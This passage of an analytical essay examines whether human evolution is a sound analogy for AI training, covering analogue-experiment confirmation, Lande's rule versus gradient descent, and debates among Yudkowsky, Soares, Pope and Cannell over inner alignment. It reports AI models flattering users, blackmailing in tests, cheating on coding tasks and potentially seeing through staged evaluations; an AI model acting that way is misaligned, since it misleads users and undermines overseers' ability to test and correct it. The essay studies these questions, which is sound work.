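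For Hawking radiation, Unruh and Ralf Schützhold supplied the reasons in 2005, when they calculated that many kinds of unknown small-scale physics would leave the radiation almost unchanged if certain assumptions hold. If experimenters then found the effect in several very different materials, this would support the claim that it is universal, and so the claim that black holes radiate too.

Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2016), in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, turned the argument into probabilities. Let E be the observation in the laboratory and M the claim that Hawking's model describes real black holes. Let X be the claim that small-scale physics makes no significant difference to the effect. In their analysis, E can affect M only by way of X. For someone who sees no such link between the two systems, P(M|E) = P(M), which means that the experiment leaves the probability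 of M where it was, even though the two models share their equations. With the link, their result amounts to

P(M|E) − P(M) = [P(X|E) − P(X)] × [P(M|X) − P(M|not X)]

The first bracket is how much the experiment raises confidence in X. The second is how much X matters for black holes.

Suppose someone gives X a probability of 60%, and thinks M is 90% likely if X is true and 10% likely if it is false. M then starts at 58%. If the experiment raises X to 75%, M rises to 70%. More successful experiments can bring X close to certainty, but M can never rise above 90%. Dardashti and colleagues call this saturation. With the values they tried, three or four successes were enough to reach saturation when X started above 50%. They also show that experimenters learn more about black holes from a material whose physics they are less sure of, because an expected result does little to raise confidence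 in X.

Crowther and colleagues reply that the argument assumes what it should prove. Fluid experiments can support the claim that anything Hawking's model describes will radiate. But to conclude that real black holes radiate, we must also assume that the model describes them, which is the point in dispute. This is a sharper form of the extrapolator's circle, because toxicologists can at least look for DNA damage in people who have eaten contaminated food.

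In their view, the version with probabilities weakens the assumption without removing it, because anyone who links X to M has already granted that black holes may belong in the same class as the fluids. They compare this to a dispute between two philosophers, one who thinks that any system organised in the right way is conscious, even a whole nation, and another who thinks this very unlikely. Watching thousands of conscious humans should not change the second philosopher's mind, since both already agree that humans are conscious.

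This objection works better against strong conclusions than weak ones. Thébault suggested in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?* (2016) that success in many different materials could quickly add up to strong support. The saturation result limits that support, and the limit depends on a person's prior beliefs about black holes. But someone who already thinks X matters for black holes does learn a little from the fluid. The second bracket in the formula has to come from knowledge of black holes, not from the experiment.

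That knowledge is limited. Crowther and colleagues point out that Unruh and Schützhold assume a violation of relativity at very small scales, and that experiments have made such a violation unlikely. Thébault himself helped to identify another weakness. *On the Universality of Hawking Radiation* (Gryb, Palacios and Thébault, 2018) compares three families of universality arguments with the best ones from the physics of materials, where a single theory explains both why the fine details of one material don't matter and why different materials behave alike. None of the arguments for Hawking radiation explains both with a single theory.

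### What Hesse and Bartha require

Both sides of this dispute agree that shared equations are not enough. Mary Hesse had reached a similar view decades earlier. She wanted a causal link within the source system and a resemblance between the matching parts of the two systems. In her comparison of sound with light, echoes correspond to reflections. According to Dardashti and colleagues, she held in 1974 that an analogy could sometimes confirm a claim, but only if the two systems shared some property besides their mathematics.

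The philosopher Paul Bartha set out two conditions for arguments by analogy in his 2010 book *By Parallel Reasoning*. Whoever makes the argument must explain how, in the source case, the known similarities are connected to the feature they want to infer in the target case. There must also be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it.

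Bartha thinks even an argument that meets both conditions makes its conclusion only plausible, meaning worth taking seriously and investigating. People usually already knew the facts it relies on, so stating the argument adds no new evidence. Dardashti and colleagues answer that experiments on fluids do produce new evidence. This answer doesn't help the argument from human evolution, because everyone who makes that argument already knew that people use contraception.

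### Two update rules

In 1979 the biologist Russell Lande published a rule for how selection changes a population's average traits in one generation. Here it is next to the rule for gradient descent:

selection: Δz̄ = G ∇ln W̄

gradient descent: Δθ = −η ∇L

In the first line, z̄ lists the population's average traits, such as leg and arm length, and W̄ is its average fitness. The gradient ∇ln W̄ measures how steeply the logarithm of average fitness rises with each trait. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances, which shows how much each trait varies for heritable reasons and how closely the traits vary together. The second line has a minus sign because training lowers the loss, while selection raises fitness.

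G sets the size of the step, as η does, but it can also change the direction. Suppose longer legs raise fitness and arm length doesn't affect it, but many of the same genes lengthen both. If each trait has a variance of 0.4 in G, their covariance is 0.2, and the slope is 0.5 for legs and zero for arms, then legs grow by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and arms grow by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Plain gradient descent would have changed only the legs. The contrast is smaller for methods such as Adam, a variant of gradient descent that scales the step separately for each parameter.

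### From random mutations to a gradient

Lande's rule describes averages. In 2022 Oliver Sourbut published a proof that starts from single mutations and arrives at gradient descent.

His simplest model treats a genome as a list of numbers and gives each possible genome a fixed fitness. A parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and only one survives. The fitter one is more likely to survive. The process repeats until a mutant survives, and the whole sequence counts as one step.

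The steps follow the gradient because fitter mutants win slightly more often. For example, a genome of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a map where fitness rises towards the north. In this example, mutations to the north, south, east and west are equally common and equally long, but a northern mutant beats the copy 51% of the time, a southern one 49%, and the other two 50%. Among the winners, east and west cancel out and northern mutants slightly outnumber southern ones, so the average step points due north, straight up the gradient, but is only 1% as long as a single mutation. Gradient descent would calculate the direction and step that way directly. Buckman makes the same comparison in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, and regards the calculation as a vastly more efficient way to find the step that selection finds by trial and error.

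The proof requires that fitness stays fixed and that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. The simplest version also leaves out sex and allows only one parent at a time. Sourbut sketched another version for a large population that mixes its genes and never splits into separate species. He said that none of the assumptions is wholly true of real organisms, and described what happens without them. If some mutations are more common than others, the average step deviates from the gradient, much as it does in Lande's rule. If fitness depends on what other organisms do, the process is closer to self-play, in which an AI system trains against copies of itself that keep improving.

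One critic objected to calling this an equivalence. In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a small random sample of the training data at each step, so the randomness in training comes from the data. Two parameters that the data always push the same way will move together, while symmetric mutations would move them independently. The proof also holds only for vanishingly small steps, but gradient descent is useful in practice partly because it works with fairly large ones.

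The critic's more serious objection was that the result applies to too many methods. In Sourbut's model, only the slope of the fitness function distinguishes one direction from another, so almost any method that tries small random changes and favours the better ones must follow the slope on average. If that is enough for equivalence, then many methods are equivalent to gradient descent, including some that produce noticeably different networks in practice.

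Sourbut accepted that he had not matched the randomness of the two processes, but doubted that this mattered for the conclusion people usually want, which is that selecting for systems that achieve something doesn't necessarily produce systems that want it. He said he had never thought this conclusion needed a mathematical proof, and he expected specific evidence about machine learning to easily replace the analogy wherever such evidence was available.

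### What the equations cover and what they leave out

The mathematics does support one similarity between natural selection and gradient descent, which is that both search locally and without foresight. They keep small changes that help immediately and can't get worse first in order to improve later. The giraffe's laryngeal nerve runs from the brain down the neck, around an artery near the heart and back up to the throat. A direct route would be far shorter, but each small lengthening of the neck only stretched the existing path. Gradient descent can likewise settle where every small change raises the loss, even though better settings exist further away.

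Neither rule contains a term for goals. The black hole case is very different because the radiation follows from the equations that the two systems share. If those equations hold near a black hole, so does the prediction. Even if the rule for gradient descent held exactly, we couldn't infer from it what a trained system wants. People also use gradient descent to fit a straight line to a set of points, and a line has no goals that could differ from its training criterion.

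Whether a system has goals, and which ones, depends on what its parameters build. In evolution they build a brain that then learns, whereas in machine learning they are the network. The update rules also don't determine which biological process corresponds to training. Buckman matches training with evolution, and a child's learning with in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Others think that training corresponds to the child's learning. Buckman acknowledges that a language model at the start of a conversation is far more capable than a newborn baby, which is a difficulty for his view. The model's parameters may already hold much of what a human has to learn after birth.

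The inference from human evolution to AI still needs a claim that plays the part of X in the analysis by Dardashti and colleagues. That claim might be that any local search that selects minds only by their results tends to give them goals that differ from its criterion, whatever the parameters build. Unruh and Schützhold had a calculation to support their version of X. Sourbut's proof doesn't provide that support here, because it is about the path the parameters take and would still hold if every resulting mind cared only about the criterion.

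The argument about AI has one advantage over the one about black holes. Crowther and colleagues define an analogue experiment as one whose target no one can access, but AI researchers can test a proposed X directly, at least on today's systems. They can't yet test future systems that are much more capable, so a version of the circularity returns for those systems.

### Should the analogy predict ordinary facts about training?

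Some critics propose a simpler test. If evolution is a good guide to the goals trained systems will develop, it should also be a good guide to other aspects of training. They say it fails this test because it doesn't help anyone choose between two similar optimizers, Adam and AdamW, and they know of no advance in machine learning that it inspired. The brain has been a better guide by this measure. Research on vision inspired convolutional networks, which process images, and research on memory inspired experience replay, in which a system trains again on stored records of its past actions.

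Defenders answer with a list of parallels. Networks can fit their training data too closely and fail on other data, just as species can become too specialised to do well outside their niche. A network that learns a second task often forgets the first, and animals that move into caves lose their sight over many generations. Training a network to resist attacks tends to make it worse at its ordinary tasks, and bacteria that resist antibiotics tend to lose out to ordinary bacteria when there are no antibiotics.

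One exchange shows why it matters that people drew up this list after they knew the facts about training. A critic noted that engineers usually lower the step size as training goes on, and said that evolution does nothing similar. A defender replied that more complex organisms tend to have lower mutation rates, so a clever person could have predicted the lower step size. That may be true, but if more complex organisms had higher mutation rates, someone could have called the mismatch one of the details in which the two processes differ.

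The critics' test is too broad in one respect. Rats are a good guide to whether aflatoxin causes liver cancer in humans even though they are a poor guide to human cholesterol, so the failure with Adam and AdamW is only weak evidence. The successes are weak evidence too, because most of the items on the defenders' list would be true of anything that adapts step by step to its present conditions. A more telling test would be to predict from the history of some species which of several goals a network will acquire when all of them earn the same reward in training, and to record that prediction before training the network.

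## Contraception and sweeteners: the argument that inner alignment will fail

The best-known argument from evolution to AI does lead to a prediction about the goals that trained systems will acquire, though not a detailed one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, devoted a chapter to it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a long online supplement.

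### The premises

Yudkowsky argues that training a system hard on an exact loss function doesn't make the system aim to minimise that function. His evidence is that humans, "the only case we know about", evolved under selection for genetic fitness but don't aim to maximise it. He also expects this mismatch to recur because a search with limited resources settles on the first solutions that score well, and he thinks systems with other aims will turn up sooner than systems that aim to minimise the loss.

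With the supplement's additions, the argument has five premises.

1. Natural selection favoured one thing in our ancestors, which was fitness.
2. It produced drives for things that used to go along with fitness, such as sweet food, sex and the company of allies.
3. It produced these drives because they were the easiest solutions to reach, and gradient descent also arrives at whatever is easiest to reach.
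4. Such drives come apart from the criterion once their owner has new ways to satisfy them.
5. Powerful AI systems will have many new ways to satisfy theirs.

The conclusion is that these systems will pursue things that differ from what their training rewarded, in ways nobody can foresee in detail.

Contraception supports the second and fourth premises. People kept the drive for sex and found a way to satisfy it without having children. *A lot of people want kids*, a page of the supplement, adds that sperm and egg banks have to pay their donors, although donating takes little effort and spreads the donor's genes. Births per woman in the most industrialised regions fell from roughly three or four in 1950 to two or fewer in 2023. Birth rates alone can't show what people want, so the page also describes a hypothetical treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other machinery,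 prevents every illness and has no side effects. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that most parents would eventually accept it, because parents love their children and care little about the DNA itself.

In a similar test in 2022, Soares had asked readers whether they would give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a calculating device that served their fitness better. These tests rely on guesses about what people would choose, while the sperm bank example relies on their actual behavior.

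The third premise connects humans to machines, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also from the supplement, defends it with the example of squirrels. Squirrels that hid nuts survived more winters, so their descendants hide nuts compulsively. To hide nuts out of a desire for descendants, a squirrel would need to understand winter, eating, mating and the links between them. Its ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain capable of this, so the instinct came first. The instinct is crude. In a handful of studies, squirrels lost more than 70% of the nuts they hid, apparently because they forgot where most of them were. Human tastes have a similar history, since genes that linked sweetness to pleasure could arise more easily than genes that built a concept of nutrition.

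The page's main example for machines is flattery. Training often rewarded language models for flattering users, and the models seem to have acquired an impulse to flatter that persists even when a user is losing touch with reality. A model whose goal was to help people would praise them only when the praise helped them.

This example fits the argument less well than the squirrels do. If training rewarded flattery, a model that flatters shows a failure of outer alignment. The model shows a failure of inner alignment only if it keeps flattering in situations where the same training process would have penalised flattery.

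Yudkowsky and Soares don't rest their whole case on evolution. According to *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, the chapter containing the analogy argues only that an AI's preferences will be weird and at least slightly different from what anyone intended. The next chapter argues that small differences are enough for disaster. One defender of the book reads the analogy as showing that the link between training and preferences is complicated. On this reading, the argument also depends on the premises that the complications are hard to spot and fix, and that some appear only after a system has reflected on its values or built other AIs.

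### Evolved drives and the taste for sugar

The biology in the second premise is fairly standard. Some researchers in the 1980s explained behaviour by supposing that people and animals strive to maximise fitness in whatever circumstances they meet. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) rejected this in *The Past Explains the Present*, arguing that when an animal behaves in ways that help it reproduce, it does so because past selection shaped its drives and the present happens to resemble the past. They say even conscious planning depends on the past, since it requires sorting new situations into categories that mattered to our ancestors.

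They later summed up the view by calling organisms "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", a phrase Yudkowsky quotes in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. His example is our taste buds, which suited a world where people ate apples and roast rabbit and were often close to starving, but now operate in one full of cheap chocolate.

Sweeteners, one of the book's own examples, show how a drive can stop tracking what it once tracked. Robin Hanson's review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), quotes the book's warning that an obedient AI might one day invent its "own sucralose version of subservience". Sucralose supplies almost no energy, but like other artificial sweeteners, it activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar, so it ought to satisfy a drive for sweetness just as well.

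Experiments on mice complicate the sweetener example. *Sweet Taste Is Complex*, a review of research on taste, reports that mice with access to sugar and an equally sweet calorie-free sweetener came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. Their intestines detect the sugar and signal the brain through the vagus nerve. When researchers silenced those nerve fibres, the mice never learned to prefer sugar, although they still liked sweet tastes. Even mice without sweet receptors develop a strong preference for sugar, according to *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference*. *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* (Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2022) traced the preference to a type of cell in the gut.

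Selection therefore gave mice two signals, an immediate liking for sweetness and a later response to sugar they have swallowed. The second signal is closer to nutrition and partly corrects the first, but it is still a proxy, because the nerve also responds to 3-OMG, a relative of glucose that the body can't use for energy. Real sugar sets off both signals, even in amounts that now make people ill.

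If people resemble mice in this respect, a sweetener is a weaker example of failure than it first appears. A learner with several signals is harder to fool than a learner with one, although it may still end up pursuing the wrong thing. The corresponding question for AI is how many independent checks training applies, which we can't learn from the human case.

The book also claims that such outcomes are hard to predict. It imagines aliens who study early humans and learn that they crave sugar, fat and salt. The aliens might expect the humans' descendants to like bear fat with honey and salt flakes best, and would not think of ice cream. *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue by Zack Davis between an optimist called Simplicia and a pessimist called Doomimir, contains a good reply. Simplicia says that aliens could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun, and wouldn't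 care about gene frequencies. Whether the outcome was predictable depends on how much detail we ask for. People who want to know if an AI will be dangerous need to know what kinds of things it will care about, as the aliens knew about sugar, but they may not need to predict specifics like ice cream.

Doomimir answers that sane aliens could also predict what trained language models will care about, and that it won't be helpfulness or honesty. He then names three things the models will care about instead, using untranslatable words. The joke illustrates a weakness in the argument, which predicts a mismatch but not what the mismatch will be.

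### Shaping a genome and shaping a mind

Selection acts on genomes, which influence how a brain learns and what it finds rewarding. The brain then forms most of its values during a lifetime. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope compares shaping values through the genome to directing a plane to a particular airport when one can only change the shape of its fuselage at take-off. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network itself. Pope concludes that we can learn "roughly nothing" from analogies to evolution about how hard alignment is in machine learning.

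Pope's own comparison has three levels.

| Role | In humans | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sets how learning works | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Steven Byrnes had drawn much the same comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, in which evolution corresponds to the engineers who write the code. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, restate the point in machine learning terms in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They compare evolution to training an algorithm that in turn trains a network. Such a network would probably have quirks that are hard to predict from the outer objective, but this doesn't show that a network trained directly by engineers is hard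 to predict.

Defenders of the analogy reply that a network has no separate compartment for values that gradient descent could adjust. Gradient descent changes whatever parameters improve the score, and the improvement may come from a motive nobody wanted. They also reply that the three-level matching is wrong. Buckman observes that human learning has no clear division between training and use, and that a broadly capable network needs an internet's worth of text, far more than anyone reads. If training is closer to evolution than to a childhood, the objection is much weaker. Which comparison is better depends partly on what human upbringing shows.

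Even if Pope is right about the levels, the difference is not a causal disanalogy for the claim that a mismatch can happen, because a mismatch doesn't require the indirect route through a genome. Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent had no genome, and its behaviour still diverged from its training criterion.

The indirect route could still have made the human mismatch larger, because selection influenced only loosely what people came to want. Anyone who uses the human case to estimate how often or how badly trained networks will go wrong has to correct for this, and nobody knows by how much.

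### Trained again in a new world

Pope's second objection concerns distribution shift. Children don't inherit what their parents learned, so each person's brain starts learning afresh in the world it is born into. People who cite contraception usually overlook this when they describe humans as trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. Comparing an ancient hunter with a modern office worker is like comparing two networks trained with the same code on different data. We would expect the difference between two such networks to be larger than the change in one network's behavior when it is given new data, so treating evolution as training makes AI look less stable than it is.

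Pope uses the example of ice cream. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favoured brains that found these foods rewarding. When a modern child eats ice cream, the child's reward circuits respond and the child wants more. The child came to like what its brain rewarded, so nothing has generalised strangely. Pope's lesson for AI developers is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He admits this isn't easy, since many reward functions are themselves learned and their makers don't know exactly what they reward.

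The objection covers most but not all of the human evidence. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many women who had grown up without it began using it as adults. Their minds had already formed by then, so their case is closer to deployment. The test is imperfect, because adults also continue to learn, and many of these women already wanted to limit their family size and now had a better way to do it.

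Pope's correction also moves the distribution shift, which now lies between the environment where selection shaped the brain's reward circuits and the one where those circuits train people. Much the same can happen in AI, where developers often train one model to imitate people's ratings of answers and then use its scores as the reward for a second model. The second model can learn to produce answers unlike any that people rated, and the scores for those answers may be wrong. The sugar example is therefore mainly a warning about rewards that stop tracking what their designers wanted, which is again an outer alignment problem. It gives less support to the claim that a system will develop the wrong goals from the right rewards.

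### A goal that nobody had a concept of

Our ancestors could not have aimed at inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Since nobody thought about fitness, no gene could spread by making people value the idea of it. Pope says it would be "an enormous coincidence" if drives that selection had shaped around food, sex and family became directed at fitness once biologists had described it. A language model, however, learns a great deal about human values from text, so training could in principle attach its motives to them.

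Hubinger and colleagues had already flagged this cause as peculiar to biology. One critic replied that early humans did have related ideas, such as having many descendants or belonging to a powerful family, and that some people value these today. That is true, but it supports the objection, because people often value the things related to fitness that their ancestors could think about but rarely value fitness itself, which their ancestors had no concept of.

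A better reply from Yudkowsky and Soares is that understanding something is different from caring about it. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* distinguishes the machinery needed to be one person from that needed to predict many. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that one can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. A model could know exactly what people mean by kindness and use that knowledge only to produce text that sounds kind.

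So having a concept of the goal makes inner alignment possible but doesn't guarantee it. But the objection also weakens the squirrel argument, which depended on the order of events. Squirrels had to hide nuts before they could understand winter, so the drive came before the concept. Language models usually learn from human text first, and developers then train them to be helpful, when the concept of helpfulness is already available. The supplement's explanation of why evolution produced crude drives doesn't apply to this later training without a further reason.

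*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that the training data are ambiguous. Most examples fit both "do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user say it helped", so even a model that understands both aims could adopt either. This is the same problem as in the red doors example. It is real, but the evidence for it comes from work on neural networks, not from our ancestors' ignorance of genetics.

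### How much guidance the process gives

Davis's dialogue raises another difference, which is how much information each process supplies. Selection depends only on which organisms leave descendants, often decades after the behaviour that mattered, and not on how they do it, so many different drives could have worked. Engineers can specify far more. A language model learns from billions of examples of text and what comes next, and Simplicia argues that this leaves much less room for strange drives. She guesses that the simplest function that predicts the next word of web text is just a predictor, with no hidden drive to seek text that is easy to predict.

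Doomimir replies that one would expect a model to behave well whether or not it is aligned, because its makers have optimised it to look good to them. Ancient humans would have looked well adapted too. More examples narrow down what a system does on similar inputs, but the dispute is about what it does on different ones.

He also cites cases outside human evolution, which could keep the argument from depending on one history. When experimenters selected insects for small populations, the insects began to eat larvae instead of restricting their breeding. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop, they got aggressive hens that made their neighbours lay less. But a hen that lays more than her neighbours by suppressing their laying still meets the breeders' criterion. The criterion itself rewarded the wrong thing, so the hens are evidence about outer alignment and can't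 supply the extra cases of inner misalignment that the argument needs.

Simplicia then questions whether fitness is the right description of what selection rewarded. A farmer who breeds cows for milk is selecting for milk, although one could insist that the cows are "really" being selected for fitness. By the farmer's standard, nature selected humans for mating, hunting, gathering, finding allies and avoiding disease, and human motives match those criteria fairly well.

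The choice of description changes the size of the mismatch without changing any fact about humans. Fitness is the better candidate for the criterion, since mating and hunting spread through a population only when they raise it. But the same choice arises for AI, where one could describe the criterion as "low loss" or as a long list of particular answers to particular questions. If an argument uses the broad description for humans and the narrow one for machines, or the reverse, its wording will create a difference between the two cases.

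### Differences that count in only one direction

Yudkowsky and Soares also think evolution and gradient descent differ in important ways, and they use the differences to argue that AI will turn out worse than humans did. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* starts with the size of the human genome, which has 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters and takes two bits to record, so the genome holds 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Selection could add only a handful of bits in each generation, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters with every batch of text.

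Our ancestors did better if others saw them as good friends. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a few genes couldn't encode all the behaviour needed to fake friendship, so selection instead produced people who really were good friends, which was simpler. They explain honesty in a similar way. Gradient descent, by contrast, can instil vast numbers of separate conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly behaviour without any friendly motive.

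*Human Values Are Contingent* describes another shortcut that networks may lack. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. A network doesn't start with a human-like brain, so it has to learn about people without using itself as a model. The page compares hoping that AI will be kind with expecting robot arms to contain blood.

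A researcher can reasonably accept one extrapolation from a source and reject another, as toxicologists do with rats. But anyone who cites a difference between two cases should check every conclusion it could affect, and the genome's limited capacity affects more than kindness. According to the supplement, the genome gave us real friendship because it had no room for anything elaborate. For much the same reason, it gave us a taste for sugar and no concept of nutrition. If gradient descent is not under the same pressure towards simple solutions, it lacks one cause of crude proxies as well as one cause of kindness.

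Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a wide channel creates a different danger. A network might fit its training closely through a great many patterns with no single motive behind them, and those patterns could generalise in any direction. This may be right, but human history is not evidence for this claim about networks, because humans passed through the narrow channel.

Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* makes the difficulty harder to avoid, because it predicted that people would rationalise their way out of the analogy by saying that "gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck". Three years later the supplement called the wider bottleneck the most important known difference between the two processes. One can hold both views if the bottleneck matters for kindness but not for proxies, though that needs an argument. Pope also doubts the premise that evolution favours simple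 solutions more strongly than gradient descent does. He sees no particular reason to believe it, and he thinks the comparison is probably invalid because evolution shapes a learning process, while gradient descent shapes what has been learned.

In a footnote elsewhere in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against generic biological comparisons, such as saying that the language models of early 2023 had reached the lizard or insect stage. They call this a stretch even for those models, because gradient descent is so different from natural selection, and they recommend only specific and narrow analogies. The failure argument can meet that standard by carrying over one specific claim, that a search that selects minds by their results tends to reach convenient drives first, but not by carrying over the whole story of human motives.

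### The charge that nothing could refute it

Barnett and colleagues object that the thesis makes no testable predictions about the systems we have. They want a theory that makes checkable claims about weaker AI, not proof that an unfriendly superintelligence exists. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new result after the fact, taking good behavior to show only that training taught the model to act well, and bad behavior to confirm that it has alien drives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. Many motives are compatible with sharing cookies, but nobody takes the sinister ones seriously without specific evidence.

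The supplement does list evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks, praised Hitler or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, learned from human text, so it fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of "alien drives". But their own theory has the same weakness, because people have misbehaved in so many ways that nearly any misconduct by an AI that can write would count as human. Neither side says in advance which behaviour would support the other's theory.

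A commenter on the essay defended structural arguments on the grounds that some failures may appear only in very capable systems, and that sceptics dismiss experiments as artificial when researchers deliberately produce a failure in a weaker system. When we can't study something directly, as with black holes, we have reason to accept indirect evidence, but a lack of evidence still doesn't support the claim.

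Parts of the thesis are easier to test than the essay suggests. Researchers can check whether training on an ambiguous reward produces the intended goal, whether a model that understands an aim adopts it, and whether models tend to learn easier proxies instead. They can't yet directly test the prediction about superintelligence. So the essay's criticism about testability applies to the book's strongest claim, that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", but not to the underlying claim about mechanisms.

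### Possible, likely or specific

None of the objections refutes the claim that a system's goals can differ from the criterion it was trained on. The critics don't deny that people knowingly pass up chances to spread their genes. Pope agrees that optimising a network for an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. Language models predict text, he writes, but have no inner desire to predict it well. Simplicia likewise calls the opposite view "a really dumb idea". The two sides agree that training doesn't copy the criterion into the system. They disagree about whether people can predict what the system learns instead, and whether the result would be acceptable.

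The human case doesn't show that a harmful mismatch is likely. Several things that contributed to the human mismatch may be absent or weaker in networks: evolution shaped brains only indirectly, through the genome; human reward circuits are older than the world they now operate in; and there was no concept of the goal. Nobody has measured how much of the mismatch each explains. The remaining claim, that convenient drives come first, needs evidence from networks. In 2022 Yudkowsky could say that human evolution was the only relevant case, but language models can now do so many kinds of work that they are a relevant case too.

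Developers also have options that evolution lacked. The philosopher William MacAskill points out that they can watch a system in many carefully chosen environments, look inside it, and train away tendencies they dislike, whereas evolution wasn't selecting for anything that would work outside its original conditions. Defenders of the book answer that nobody can rehearse the most important change of conditions, when an AI gains real power. They argue that an AI's behaviour with limited power doesn't show how it would behave with much more, and that a clever AI would see through a staged test. This is a serious worry about testing, but it doesn't depend on the evolutionary case, because it would be just as serious if humans had turned out to be perfect maximisers of fitness.

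The specific prediction that AI will have alien goals and kill us in pursuing them gets the least support. *Human Values Are Contingent* traces our values to accidents of primate history, and the supplement says elsewhere that a second run of evolution from the jellyfish onwards would almost certainly end differently. If so, the human outcome is a poor guide to any particular outcome in machines, good or bad. Hanson adds that the reasoning proves too much, since it would also condemn any human descendants whom selection or culture had changed. A reply beneath his review says that good things last when those who value them deliberately pass them on, just as an engine survives intelligent changes to its design but not random ones. The two sides disagree about whether training is more like intelligent design or random change, and evolution can't settle this because it had no designer who could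 succeed or fail.

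## Human population growth: the argument that inner alignment will succeed

Evolution had a criterion for success, though no designer, and Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks humans have done spectacularly well by that criterion. His *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) measures a species' success by the number of copies of the genes that define it. On this measure, humans score more than 10,000 if a typical great ape species scores 1. The arithmetic is about right, since there are over eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

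Cannell cares mainly about how far the human population is from zero. The evolutionary equivalent of the extinction his opponents predict would be a species that became intelligent, lost interest in reproducing and died out. If that happened often, he would expect traces of it, such as ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, but nobody has found any.

He put the case more compactly in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue later that year with the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre. For about 10,000 years, people have changed the world to suit what their brains value rather than fitness. If those values had badly mismatched fitness, the world would now contain few human genes. It contains a huge number, so the mismatch can't have done much harm.

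Cannell doesn't think contraception undermines this argument. He accuses people who cite it of the "naive engineer fallacy", criticising one part of a design while ignoring how well the whole works. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and one that worked out how every meal affected the spread of its genes would have done badly. Evolution instead gave people many overlapping drives. These can fail in most individuals without endangering the species, and in many species only a small minority of animals ever reproduce. Some people do set out to have as many descendants as possible, including men who go to great lengths to donate sperm. Cannell argues that if the other drives began to fail, the genes behind this behaviour would become more common.

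### Two genes

TekhneMakre objects that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that have a large number of copies. A thought experiment with two genes shows how much the two measures can diverge.

Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but each copy of A makes every member reproduce slightly less. Suppose carriers always leave 10% more young than non-carriers, and everyone leaves 20% fewer young once the whole species has the gene. A spreads to everyone because carriers always out-reproduce non-carriers. Each animal then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many young as before. A previously stable population now shrinks by 12% per generation, and 28% is left after ten generations.

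Gene B does the reverse. Carriers leave 10% fewer young than non-carriers, but everyone would leave 20% more if the whole species had it. The population would then grow by 8% per generation, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. This never happens, because non-carriers leave more young at every stage and B disappears.

Trees are a real case that resembles gene A. A bush that grows a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water and nutrients, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they shade each other and grow wood with energy that could have gone into fruit, and the average plant leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did.

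The example depends on B helping carriers and non-carriers equally. If B mainly helped close relatives, who are likely to carry it too, it could spread in the way Hamilton described. TekhneMakre also grants that selection comes closer to favouring total numbers while a species has room to grow, but says this doesn't last because the species soon fills the available space.

Another commenter replied that relative frequency is an absurd measure of success, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would get a perfect score if all ten carried it. This is a fair point about the word "success", but it doesn't show that selection favours anything else, since selection can drive a species to extinction.

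Cannell replied that selection also acts on groups and species. Groups that A has ruined lose out to groups without it, and organisms have evolved defences against some genes that spread at their expense, such as stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. Such selection does occur, but species form and die out far less often than their members are born and die, so competition between species has had few chances to shape anything as intricate as a brain. TekhneMakre thinks that nearly all the selection that produced human minds took place within the species, and if so, relative frequency is the criterion that matters for inner alignment.

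### What to count

The table shows that humans don't succeed on every reasonable definition of fitness. Cannell thinks they do, so he calls arguments over the exact definition "irrelevant and uninteresting".

| What we count | How humans score today | Problem with the measure |
|---|---|---|
| A person's share of the next generation's genes, compared with what that person could achieve | Low, since most people pass up easy chances such as sperm donation | A gene that ruins its species can score perfectly |
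| Total copies of the species' genes | Very high | Gene B would raise the total, but selection removes it |
| Total body mass | High, but lower than cattle | Cattle owe their numbers to farmers |
| Survival of the species | A pass so far | Every living species passes |
| Spread of heritable traits, whatever carries them | Depends on the trait | Traits that everyone shares have no rivals to beat |

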